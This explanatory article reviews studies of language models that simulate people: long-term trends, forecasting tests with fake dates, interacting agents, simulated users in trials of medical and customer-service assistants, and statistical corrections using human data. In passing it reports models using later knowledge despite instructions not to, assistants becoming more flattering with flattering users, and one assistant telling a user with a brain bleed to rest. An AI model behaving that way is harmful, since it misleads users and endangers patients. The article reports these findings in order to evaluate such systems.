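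To translate this into accuracy, Ziems and colleagues tested 35 larger open models. The best on this task, Yi 1.5 34B, got 65 percent of the answers right. They estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would require more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would level off at about 77 percent. By contrast, they estimate that 40 times as much computing power would raise accuracy from 72 to 90 percent on one psychology experiment about learning from rewards.

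These are rough extrapolations far beyond the range of the 85 models. They cover only base models, which have had no training as assistants or in step-by-step reasoning, so they don't set an upper limit on the performance of current commercial systems. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. Many people give the same answer in wave after wave, so a model can score well by repeating the previous answer without predicting any change, and the 2019 answers come only from people who were still alive and in the study after 33 years.

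### When the model knows what happened next

Memorised results can distort tests of trends as well as tests of single experiments, and so can information in the training data about other events from the same period. If a clinic started its reminders in January 2020, for example, the training data of any current model would include the fact that a pandemic soon reduced clinic visits.

Whether a model should have information about events during the simulated period depends on the purpose. To estimate what a clinic's attendance would have been in 2020 without reminders, the simulation should include the pandemic, because it would have kept patients away with or without them. The simulation should not use the clinic's own report of how attendance changed after the reminders. But if the clinic is testing whether the method can predict next year's attendance, information about the pandemic makes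 the method look better than it is, because the model won't have such information about next year.

Telling the model to ignore later events may not work. The best evidence comes from economic forecasting rather than experiments on behaviour. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked three models to forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. Each prompt gave the latest figures for these indicators and told the model to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the forecast date. A second version kept the same figures and cutoff but falsely gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts in both versions.

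The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per version. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for all three variables. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one. They usually treated the real date as the start of a recession, and emphasized the risk of inflation more under the fake date.

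In a second test, the cutoff was the forecast date, and all three models failed again. One forecast dated August 2008 referred to the collapse in oil prices later that year. Such explicit references were rare, so reading a model's explanation is a poor way to tell whether it used later knowledge.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used knowledge of later events, because it might respond differently to different years. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts across many future dates. Changing the future date made some difference, but usually much less than switching from a real date to a fake one. A clinic could use the same idea by giving the simulation its 2019 records with the dates changed to 2030.

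A model that can state the real outcome also won't necessarily reproduce it in a simulation. When asked directly, all six models in the Shin-Kori study correctly stated that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, yet their simulated panels favoured the opposite. Recall of the outcome doesn't explain this failure, since giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real panel and moved three further away.

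Testing a model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff, as Vivalt did, avoids the problem. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) emphasises this approach in testing fixed open models with documented cutoffs on the 2021 wave of an American household panel. It estimates how many real observations a researcher would need to predict as well as the model does, from about 20 for hourly wages to about 600 for homeownership. But these predictions are about how people differ within one wave. Testing a trend takes longer, since a clinic that wants to check a simulated year has to wait a year for the real outcomes.

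### When simulated people respond to each other

In some simulations, people influence each other, so errors can also spread from one person to another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Emilio Ferrara's group at the University of Southern California, tested how much the results depend on details that shouldn't matter. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the other player got nothing.

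The researchers gave both players the same persona, a strategic player, written in several formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph and 23.0 percent of the time when it was a descriptive list meant to be equivalent. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

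Interaction between the players caused much of this effect. The change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points when it played against a copy of itself, but by 27.1 points on average against opponents that followed a fixed rule, such as always cooperating. A likely reason is that early cooperation encourages more cooperation and early defection provokes retaliation. Playing against a copy also increased the effect of the format for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek.

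A second simulation placed 100 people with fixed opinions on a social network for 15 rounds. With personas written in prose instead of bullet points, GPT-5.2's simulated users chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7 percent of the time, but directed it at the same post only 55.1 percent of the time. They also interacted more with people they disagreed with, which a check of action types alone would have missed.

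Ye and colleagues didn't test a treatment, and the effect of the persona format might cancel out if both arms use the same one. But a treatment that encourages cooperation could raise it by at most 2 percentage points from 98 percent, compared with up to 77 points from 23 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that claims about policies and interventions need the strictest checks of this kind. At a minimum, a researcher can rewrite the personas in another format, rerun both arms and see whether the estimated effect holds.

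A simulation should be sensitive to some changes. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed only the rules of exchange in a small simulated market, and outcomes shifted about as much as they do between very different families of models. Market rules also affect real traders, so the simulation should respond to them, though perhaps not by the same amount.

### Trajectories with an intervention

Very few studies compare simulated and observed trajectories after an intervention. The Shin-Kori study does, but the real poll had no control group in these comparisons, so even the observed change can't be attributed to deliberation alone.

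*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an effect. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate Twitter users over 20 time steps, each with a feed of 40 real posts. Adding two news posts to every feed raised the share of news among the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows by 6.55 percentage points, and adding four raised it by 10.98. The researchers compared these effects with those from a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024) that steered YouTube's recommendations towards news. They divided each effect by the increase in the share of news on offer, because the amounts of added news differed.

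| | Increase in news shown | Increase in news share of activity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Simulated users, two posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulated users, four posts added | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The similarity between the ratios is weaker evidence than it seems. A user who clicked on posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because the news share of their clicks would rise as much as the news share of their feed. The two studies also measured different behaviour on different platforms. The comparison uses averages over the whole period, so it doesn't test whether the effect grows or fades.

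The largest simulated effect came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed, which raised news engagement to more than four times the level reached by adding four posts. There is no comparable human experiment. In the control group, 70 percent of engagement went to the first three posts, and Li and colleagues warn that the model processes a feed as one long text instead of scrolling through it.

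Natural disruptions can also test these simulations. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) compared simulated daily activities with real ones during a heatwave. The correlation was 0.84 when they grounded the simulation in real data and 0.35 when they didn't. On normal days, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.53, respectively. These figures measure how closely simulated activities matched real ones in each period, not how accurately the simulation reproduced the change between normal days and the heatwave.

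Health researchers have compared trajectories in more detail, but with other kinds of models. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a simulator fitted to 28 participants in a trial of activity suggestions. Over weeks 2 to 12, it reproduced each person's general level and broad trend better than their short-term changes. The researchers then ran it for 36 weeks under three policies: always sending suggestions, never sending them, and sending them half the time. All 8,400 simulated trajectories stayed numerically stable, but the trial's observations end long before week 36, so the later weeks can't be checked against them.

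Language models can simulate much longer trials. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) simulated several decades in the lives of 2,500 personas. Each persona had four copies, which received either a resilience programme or a sham version at age 6 or 18. A real trial with six-year-olds would have to run for just as long to show whether the simulated lives are right.

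## Simulated users in tests of AI assistants

A developer can use simulated users to test whether people fare better with one AI assistant than with another, or with none. Simulated users are simulated participants that hold a conversation with the assistant.

In a test of an AI assistant, the treatment varies with what the user writes, unlike a fixed reminder or price. If a simulated user describes a problem more clearly than a real person would, the assistant gives better advice, and the test overstates how well people would do. The conversation can also cause user drift, as it did in Lin and colleagues' tests of book and film recommendations.

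### A trial of medical assistants

The clearest comparison with people comes from a preregistered randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

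Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, they chose which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each arm produced 600 responses.

After planning the trial, the researchers added a simulated version in which a language model played the patient. Its prompt contained the scenario, both questions and an instruction to consult one of the three assistants. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant, or 300 in all.

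| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control arm chose the right service about as often as the people with assistants did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 47 percent. A developer who compared the simulated users with this real control arm would conclude that the assistants raised the share of people who named a relevant condition by about 13 percentage points. In the trial, that share was lower among people with assistants than in the control arm, by about the same amount.

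Bean and colleagues did not simulate the control arm, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a language model playing a person without an assistant still has its own medical knowledge. Simulated users are therefore especially unsuitable for testing whether people do better with an assistant than without one.

The trial provides little evidence on whether simulation can predict which of several assistants helps people most. The researchers compared simulated and real results scenario by scenario for each assistant, but did not test whether the simulation ranked the three correctly. The real results also gave little basis for ranking them, since no assistant detectably changed people's choice of service.

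Simulated users' accuracy gave some indication of which scenarios real users would get right when choosing a service, but none when naming conditions. When choosing a service, simulated users were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant. With GPT-4o, the slope relating real accuracy to simulated accuracy was 0.33, give or take 0.25, which means real users did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. The slopes for the other two assistants were slightly lower and less certain. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative.

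### What real users leave out and overlook

Information was lost in both directions between people and the assistants. The assistants named a relevant condition in 91 to 99 percent of cases on their own, but in only 66 to 73 percent when they talked with people. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Benchmarks give the model a ready-made case, while patients have to put one together themselves, a difference that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap".

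The assistants made mistakes too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even when an assistant named the right condition, it usually named wrong ones as well. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, hardly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. So the main problem may have been that people couldn't tell good advice from bad, rather than that they distrusted good advice. A simulated patient has an advantage over real users because it has enough medical knowledge to recognise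 which symptoms to report and which suggestions make sense.

### Customers who make the job easy

Simulated users are also too helpful in customer service tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that normally uses a simulated customer. The same assistant completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

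Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49 percent of messages were polite, compared with 15 percent for people, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent for people. In a small test, the researchers used these findings to write a more realistic persona. The messages became more human in some ways, but the simulated success rates moved further from the real ones.

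Simulated users who are easier to serve than real ones can distort a comparison between assistants only if they help some assistants more than others. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two booking assistants, and only one of them asks for details that the patient forgot to give. With real patients, that assistant completes 70 percent of bookings and the other completes 55 percent. With simulated patients who never forget anything, both complete 85 percent, because asking for missing details no longer gives the first assistant an advantage.

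Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found larger errors on some groups of tasks than in the overall average. They chose 18 retail tasks so that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50 percent. With American participants, it averaged 45.2 percent. But on tasks where GPT-4o always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time. Some of these gaps are due to chance, since the researchers ran each simulated task just five times and then grouped tasks by the result.

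The average also hid a difference between groups. The assistant succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers had no particular dialect, so a developer who relied on them would not have seen this difference.

### Whether the ranking survives

Neither customer-service study tested several assistants with human users, but other studies have. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or for writing a document, and then rated the assistants. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the users and rate the assistants. They calculated the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings across 27 combinations, such as each assistant at each level of difficulty.

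| | Maths tutoring | Writing a document |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulated user | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Cost of a simulated conversation with a profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a human conversation | $5.33 | $6.50 |

The profiles described how a person writes and interacts and, for some tasks, what they know or prefer. Simulated users given these profiles wrote much shorter messages. In tutoring, the average fell from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for real students. However, the researchers extracted each profile from the same real conversation that the simulation was meant to match. A developer testing a new assistant has to take profiles from conversations with older ones, and the correlations may not hold for the new one.

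Dou and colleagues then used the best simulated users to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones that no participant had tried. For document writing, 17 of the 18 received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Correlations of about 0.7 give little reason to trust the order within such a narrow range.

The best agreement between simulated and real users comes from a study of AI interviewers, which ask people open-ended questions for research. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these interviewers on three topics with 450 people, and ran the same studies with simulated participants. The correlation between the real and simulated results averaged 0.86 across 12 measures, and rank correlations were similar. Using a much smaller model to simulate the participants barely lowered the average correlation.

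The simulated and real results agreed partly because many of the measures describe what the interviewer does, such as asking leading questions, and depend less on the participant's inner reactions. Matching the simulated participants' mix of traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share, to that of real participants also helped. Each correlation covers 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, so differences between topics may have raised it. Agreement was weakest for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). Real participants who felt uncomfortable often said so only afterwards, whereas simulated participants said so at once, which prompted the interviewer to change the subject.

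A ranking can also be right even when the individual judgements behind it are poor. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a Llama model, and used GPT-4o to simulate each person. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the four versions matched the human one. But the simulated users picked the same favourite as their human counterparts only 32.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. They also ranked the version that came first in the prompt as best 44.9 percent of the time, and the version that came last as best only 7.2 percent of the time. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias didn't ruin the overall ranking.

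Simulated users still have difficulty ranking systems of similar quality. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated users' satisfaction with an official ranking of 12 search systems by NIST, the American standards institute. The agreement was 0.66 on Kendall's scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Among the six closest systems, it was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's. A model that judged whether the search results were relevant, without simulating a user, matched the ranking about as well as the simulated users did. Simulating a user may therefore add little when some assistants are plainly better than others.

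### When the developer has trained against the simulation

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to train a Google model to interview psychiatric patients. They then compared it with the version without this training in 60 scenarios, once with psychiatrists playing the patients and once with simulated patients. The same AI grader scored both sets of interviews on a scale from 0 to 1.

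The trained version scored higher than the untrained one in both settings, by 0.21 with the psychiatrists and by 0.34 with the simulated patients. Simulation raised the trained version's score by 0.23 and the untrained version's by 0.10, so the two biases did not cancel out and the simulation overstated the advantage by 0.13. One likely reason is that the trained version had practised on this same simulator. Simulation also did poorly at predicting which scenarios would benefit most from the training, with a correlation of only 0.14.

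In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on conversations with a model that played the user. The assistant then scored higher with that simulated user, but 283 real people preferred it to the original only 51 percent of the time. An assistant trained with a simulator built from real users' messages was preferred 58 percent of the time.

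But such simulators aren't better for every test. In the customer-service study, four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation did worse than most general ones, probably because they were poor at following complicated task instructions. Using several simulators is a sensible check, but they can share the same faults, and *Wrong Together* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as evidence that they are right.

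### When the outcome is harm

Simulated users can reveal dangerous behaviour in an assistant without anyone getting hurt. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 difficult cases, including patients who hid a crisis behind minor complaints. In 12.9 percent of these cases, the trained assistant failed to send patients to urgent care when they needed it, compared with 30.5 percent for the untrained one. Each failure is a real fault in the assistant, even though the patient was simulated. But the researchers designed the cases to provoke mistakes, so 12.9 percent is not an estimate of how often the assistant would fail real patients.

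A good result with simulated users is less informative than a bad one, because whether bad advice does harm depends on what people do with it. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated replies to an AI assistant at the same point in a conversation. When the assistant wrongly challenged something the user had said, a GPT-based simulated user disputed it 49 percent of the time, while real users did so 24 percent of the time. When the assistant wrongly agreed with the user, the figures were 58 and 12 percent. A test with this simulator would greatly understate how often people let an error pass. For some other simulators, the difference between responses to being challenged and being agreed with was closer to that of real users, so developers need to check the simulator they use.

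Harm that builds up over a conversation is harder still to simulate. Kirk and colleagues found that when real people talked to the models, a more flattering user led to a more flattering model, and vice versa. With simulated users, the model became less flattering after the user became more so. A developer who used simulated users to test whether an assistant draws people into unhealthy dependence could get the direction of the effect wrong. The simulated conversations about emotional wellbeing were also far more alike than the real ones, so tests that rely on them would miss many of the people most at risk.

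A simulated test is often good enough for choosing which versions of an assistant to develop further, particularly if the differences between them are large. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A claim that an assistant benefits people, or is safe for them, needs a randomised trial comparing it with what they would otherwise use. The trial can start with invented scenarios, as Bean and colleagues' did, but these don't reproduce the fear and urgency of being ill.

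Even a human trial can miss rare harm. If 600 people used an assistant and none was harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.5 percent, or 5,000 people per million. To detect harm that rare, a developer would have to release the assistant gradually, with clinicians supervising, and track what happens to its users.

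## Correcting simulations with human data

A developer or clinic that has to run a human trial can still use simulated answers, because even biased predictions contain some information about how people will respond. The real outcomes can then be used to measure how far off the predictions are.

### Repairing the simulation or correcting the estimate

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using human data. In the heuristic approach, researchers change the prompt, the model's settings or its training until the simulated answers look human, then trust the simulation in a related situation where they have no human answers. In statistical calibration, researchers accept that the simulation is biased, collect human answers to some of the same questions, and use the difference between the human and simulated answers to correct the final estimate.

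Hullman and colleagues consider the heuristic approach fine for exploration, such as deciding which hypotheses to test, but not for confirming a result. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), they give two conditions for replacing human answers with simulated ones. The model must not have been trained on the situations under study, and the replacement must not change the averages that determine the estimate. For an average treatment effect, the second condition means that the average simulated outcome must have the same bias in both arms, which only human outcomes from both arms could establish.

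Testing a random sample of treatments on people avoids the problem of memorised experiments. Suppose a clinic has written 200 possible reminders and tests a random 30 of them on patients. The simulation's average error on those 30 is a fair estimate of its average error on all 200, even if the model has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't correct the error, though, and it is fair only if the clinic didn't use the same 30 to improve its prompt.

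### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known calibration method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Suppose a clinic simulates a new reminder on a large set of personas that represent its patients, and gets an effect of 8 points. It also runs a small randomised pilot, in which the real effect is 5 points. When it simulates the pilot patients, it gets 9. The simulation is 4 points too high for the people the clinic can check, so the clinic takes 4 points off the large simulation:

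8 + (5 − 9) = 4 points

Each pilot patient is in only one arm, so the clinic makes the correction arm by arm.

| | Treatment arm | Control arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulation | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Pilot patients, simulated | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Pilot patients, real | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 56% | 4 points |

The answer is below the pilot's estimate of 5, even though the pilot is the only real evidence, because it corrects for a difference between the pilot's two arms. Writing the sum as 5 − (9 − 8) shows this correction of 1 point. The model predicts that the pilot's treatment arm would attend 2 points more often than patients in general would with the reminder, but that its control arm would attend only 1 point more often than patients in general would without it. The lottery probably put slightly more reliable patients in the treatment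 arm, which made the reminder look 1 point better than it is.

Only the difference between the two simulated effects matters. If the model exaggerated both by another 20 points, the sum would be 28 + (5 − 29), which is still 4.

PPI therefore doesn't assume that the simulation is accurate, but it does assume that:

- the pilot patients and the personas come from the same population, or the clinic can reweight one group to match the other;
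- the clinic assigned the reminder at random in the pilot and measured real attendance;
- the clinic used the same model and prompt for both simulations, and the model didn't train on the pilot's results;
- the pilot is large enough to estimate the correction and its uncertainty.

If the pilot includes only students, for example, the clinic learns how wrong the model is about students.

Hullman and colleagues find that researchers often misunderstand what "unbiased" means here. It means that the errors would average out if the pilot were repeated many times, but the estimate from any single pilot can still be far off. With 100 patients per arm, the pilot's estimate of 5 points has a typical error of about 7 points, and PPI may barely reduce that error.

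### How much the simulation saves

The clinic doesn't have to apply the full correction. It can choose a weight, λ, and calculate 5 − λ(9 − 8). A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and a weight of 1 gives the 4 points above. The best weight depends on how well the simulated outcomes predict the real ones, which the clinic can estimate from the pilot. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, give a formula for the variance with the best weight. For the average outcome in one arm, with n people and N further simulated people, it comes to

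variance compared with people alone = 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

When N is much larger than n, this is about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across people in the same arm. The much higher correlations between simulated and measured effects across many treatments do not affect it. For the digital twins in the mega-study, ρ averaged 0.20, so ρ² is 0.04 and the saving is about 4 percent.

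The next table assumes unlimited simulated answers that vary as much as real ones.

| Correlation across people | Variance, best weight | Variance, full correction | What 1,000 people are worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 160% | 1,042 people |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 1,333 people |
| 0.8 | 36% | 40% | 2,778 people |

If the correlation is below 0.5, the full correction leaves the clinic's estimate unbiased but noisier than it would be without the simulation.

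In practice, simulated responses have only modestly reduced the number of human responses needed. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Broska and colleagues (2025) that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined estimates were at best as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions, so replacing one human decision took at least about 78 simulated ones. Another team, working with two large social surveys and 100 human responses, gained at most 14 percent. Better models would help only up to a point, because people's answers are partly unpredictable.

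A researcher who trusts only the direction of a simulated effect can use that alone. A standard test allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, split equally between wrongly concluding that the reminder helps and wrongly concluding that it harms. Benomar and colleagues keep the total at 5 percent but assign more of it to the predicted direction, for example 3.75 percent to that direction and 1.25 percent to the other. With this split, the test is guaranteed at least 75 percent of the power of a one-sided test if the prediction is right, and at least half the power of the usual two-sided test if it is wrong.

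### Predictions inside a trial

Predictions can make a trial more precise without any extra personas. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend predicting each participant's outcome and adding the prediction to an ordinary regression, as researchers already do with age or income. The regression estimates how much weight to give the prediction, so if the predictions are useless, the weight shrinks towards zero and the result is the difference between the arms. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) also treats the prediction as a covariate and makes no assumption about its quality. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a more elaborate calibration method.

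Arbour and colleagues tried several methods on two experiments, each with 600 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel. The experiments compared opt-in with opt-out wording for organ donation and for green energy. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, predicted each person's choice from their full profile.

| Method | Organ donation: effect | Change in variance | Green energy: effect | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
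| People alone | +4.4 points | – | +24.7 points | – |
| Real people compared with their own twins | −27.8 points | −49% | −19.6 points | −13% |
| Full correction | +7.2 points | +36% | +26.9 points | +8% |
| Regression with the prediction | +4.4 points | −2% | +24.7 points | −14% |

The second row uses simulated counterfactuals most directly. Each person has one real outcome, the twin supplies the missing one, and the researcher averages the differences. This reversed the sign of both effects because the estimate included all of the twins' level bias. For organ donation, it was the worst estimate but had the smallest variance, so it looked the most precise.

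The regression did no harm, but it helped noticeably only with green energy, where the correlation was 0.37 rather than 0.13. Simpler predictors can do better than language models. In an email marketing trial with 42,613 customers, GPT-5.4's predictions cut the variance by 1.1 percent, while a simple regression on purchase history and other customer data cut it by 2.9 percent. In an experiment on an online platform's search results, a language model's predictions cut the variance by 1.3 percent, the users' own past behaviour cut it by 15.5 percent, and the two together cut it by 16.4 percent. A clinic with years of attendance records should use those first. Language models help more when the useful information is in text, which an ordinary regression can't process.

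Sometimes researchers can afford to measure the outcome for only some participants but can get a prediction for everyone. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) call this a mixed-subjects trial and derive estimators that remain unbiased even in small samples, including versions that tune the weight on the predictions separately in each arm. Their software package, *mixedsubjects* (2026), offers seven estimators and helps researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

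As a rough rule, if a trial buys a prediction for every participant, the predictions are worth buying when each costs less than ρ² / (1 − ρ²) times the cost of a human response. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 and $5 per human response, that limit is about 21 cents. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) says that such designs can substantially increase precision. Gains that large would require much higher correlations than the twins have achieved.

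### Amazon's marketing tests

Companies would often prefer to skip the trial and rely on simulation. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, checked how well this would have worked for 67 past marketing tests. Each test compared two versions of something like a banner by the share of customers who clicked. For each test, they used a general-purpose model and customers' behavioural profiles to simulate 1,000 of the real customers.

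They divide the error of a simulated effect into two parts:

simulated effect − true effect = approximation error + subsampling error

The approximation error is the error that would remain after simulating every customer in the test. The subsampling error comes from simulating only 1,000 of them. Showing each simulated customer both versions reduced the subsampling error, which cut standard errors by a factor of 2.4. It also raised the share of tests with the right sign from 65 to 70 percent. But it didn't reduce the approximation error, which was the larger problem. The simulated effects differed from the measured ones by several times the size of a typical measured effect.

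Hut and Masoero also sorted the tests into launch, harmful and inconclusive, according to the probability that the new version was better. The simulation put 41 percent of tests in the right category, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. The standard error is 6 points, so the difference could be luck.

Another of their measures, sign overlap, is 1 minus the gap between two probabilities that the new version is better, one from the real test and one from the simulation. If the real test gives 60 percent and the simulation 90, the overlap is 0.7. The average across the 67 tests was also 0.7, but a forecaster who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.75, because many of the real tests were so noisy that their own probabilities were close to 50 percent. In the version of the paper for a 2026 conference, Hut and Masoero compared the average with a floor of 0.50 and concluded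 that the simulation had picked up the direction of effects, but they withdrew that claim in their revised version.

The share of correct signs is stronger evidence for the simulation. It predicted the sign correctly 70 percent of the time, about two standard errors above the 57 percent that always predicting an improvement would have achieved. The simulation may have some predictive value, but the benchmark is too noisy to be sure, since even a repeat of the same real experiment would agree with the original sign only 69 percent of the time.

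A different Amazon team got better results in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*. The simulation predicted the right direction in 75 percent of click tests and 80 percent of subscription tests when simulated customers rated two versions side by side, compared with 40 and 45 percent, no better than guessing, when they rated each version alone. But the team had dropped more than half of the candidate tests because their outcomes were unclear, and used only 20 of each kind. They also chose the best of four question formats on the same tests, which inflates that format's measured accuracy.

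### Calibration without a trial

Hut and Masoero's most striking number comes from a correction that requires no experiment. It works as follows.

1. Take a period before the marketing test, when every customer saw the same thing.
2. Simulate each customer's clicks in that period, without giving the model the real ones.
3. Fit a curve that converts simulated clicks into real clicks.
4. Simulate both versions in the test, and pass the results through the curve before subtracting.

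On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold, after allowing for noise in the real results.

Predicting zero effect for every banner might have worked as well as calibrating the simulation. The measured effects were small and the raw errors were several times larger, so a forecast of zero would also have cut the error substantially. Calibration cut the squared error 77-fold, which is roughly a ninefold cut in the typical error. A forecast of zero would have matched that if the typical true effect was about a ninth of the typical raw error. Hut and Masoero don't report how a forecast of zero would have scored, so the 77-fold figure is not evidence that the simulation contained any information about the banners' effects.

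The method also tends to shrink effects towards zero by construction. The earlier period contains no treatment, so the curve can capture only how simulated clicking relates to real clicking. If that relationship is weak, the curve is almost flat and gives both versions of the banner nearly the same click rate, so the calibrated effect is close to zero whatever the model predicted. If the simulated customers answer only yes or no, the correction multiplies the simulated effect by a single positive number, so it can't correct a wrong sign.

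The correction can still be useful, because shrinking an exaggerated forecast is better than believing it. But a clinic that calibrated on its attendance before reminders should compare the corrected forecast with a forecast of zero effect, as Vivalt did with her economic forecasts.

### Learning from earlier experiments

A company that has run many experiments can use them to calibrate the simulation of a new one. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Joel Persson and two colleagues at Spotify work out when this is valid. They borrow the idea of a surrogate endpoint from medicine, where researchers may measure blood pressure because waiting to see who has a stroke would take too long. Here, the simulated outcome is the surrogate for the real one.

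Suppose a clinic has tested several reminders on patients and simulated the same patients. Among those with a simulated 70 percent chance of attending, 60 percent came. Among those with a simulated 80 percent chance, 65 percent came. If a new reminder raises every patient's simulated chance from 70 to 80 percent, the clinic predicts that real attendance will rise by 5 percentage points. This prediction can be right even if the simulation gets both the attendance rates and the size of the effect wrong, as long as the same conversion from simulated to real attendance holds for the new reminder.

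**Surrogacy** means that once we know a patient's characteristics and simulated outcome, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the real outcome. This fails if, for example, the new text contains a link for rescheduling that has no effect on the simulation. The simulated chance of attending is still 80 percent, but 75 percent of patients now come. The true effect is 15 points, while the clinic predicts 5.

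**Comparability** means that the same conversion applies to the patients in the old trials and the people in the new simulation. It also requires the two groups' simulated chances to overlap. If no one in the old trials had a simulated chance above 85 percent, the clinic has no basis for converting a simulated chance of 95 percent.

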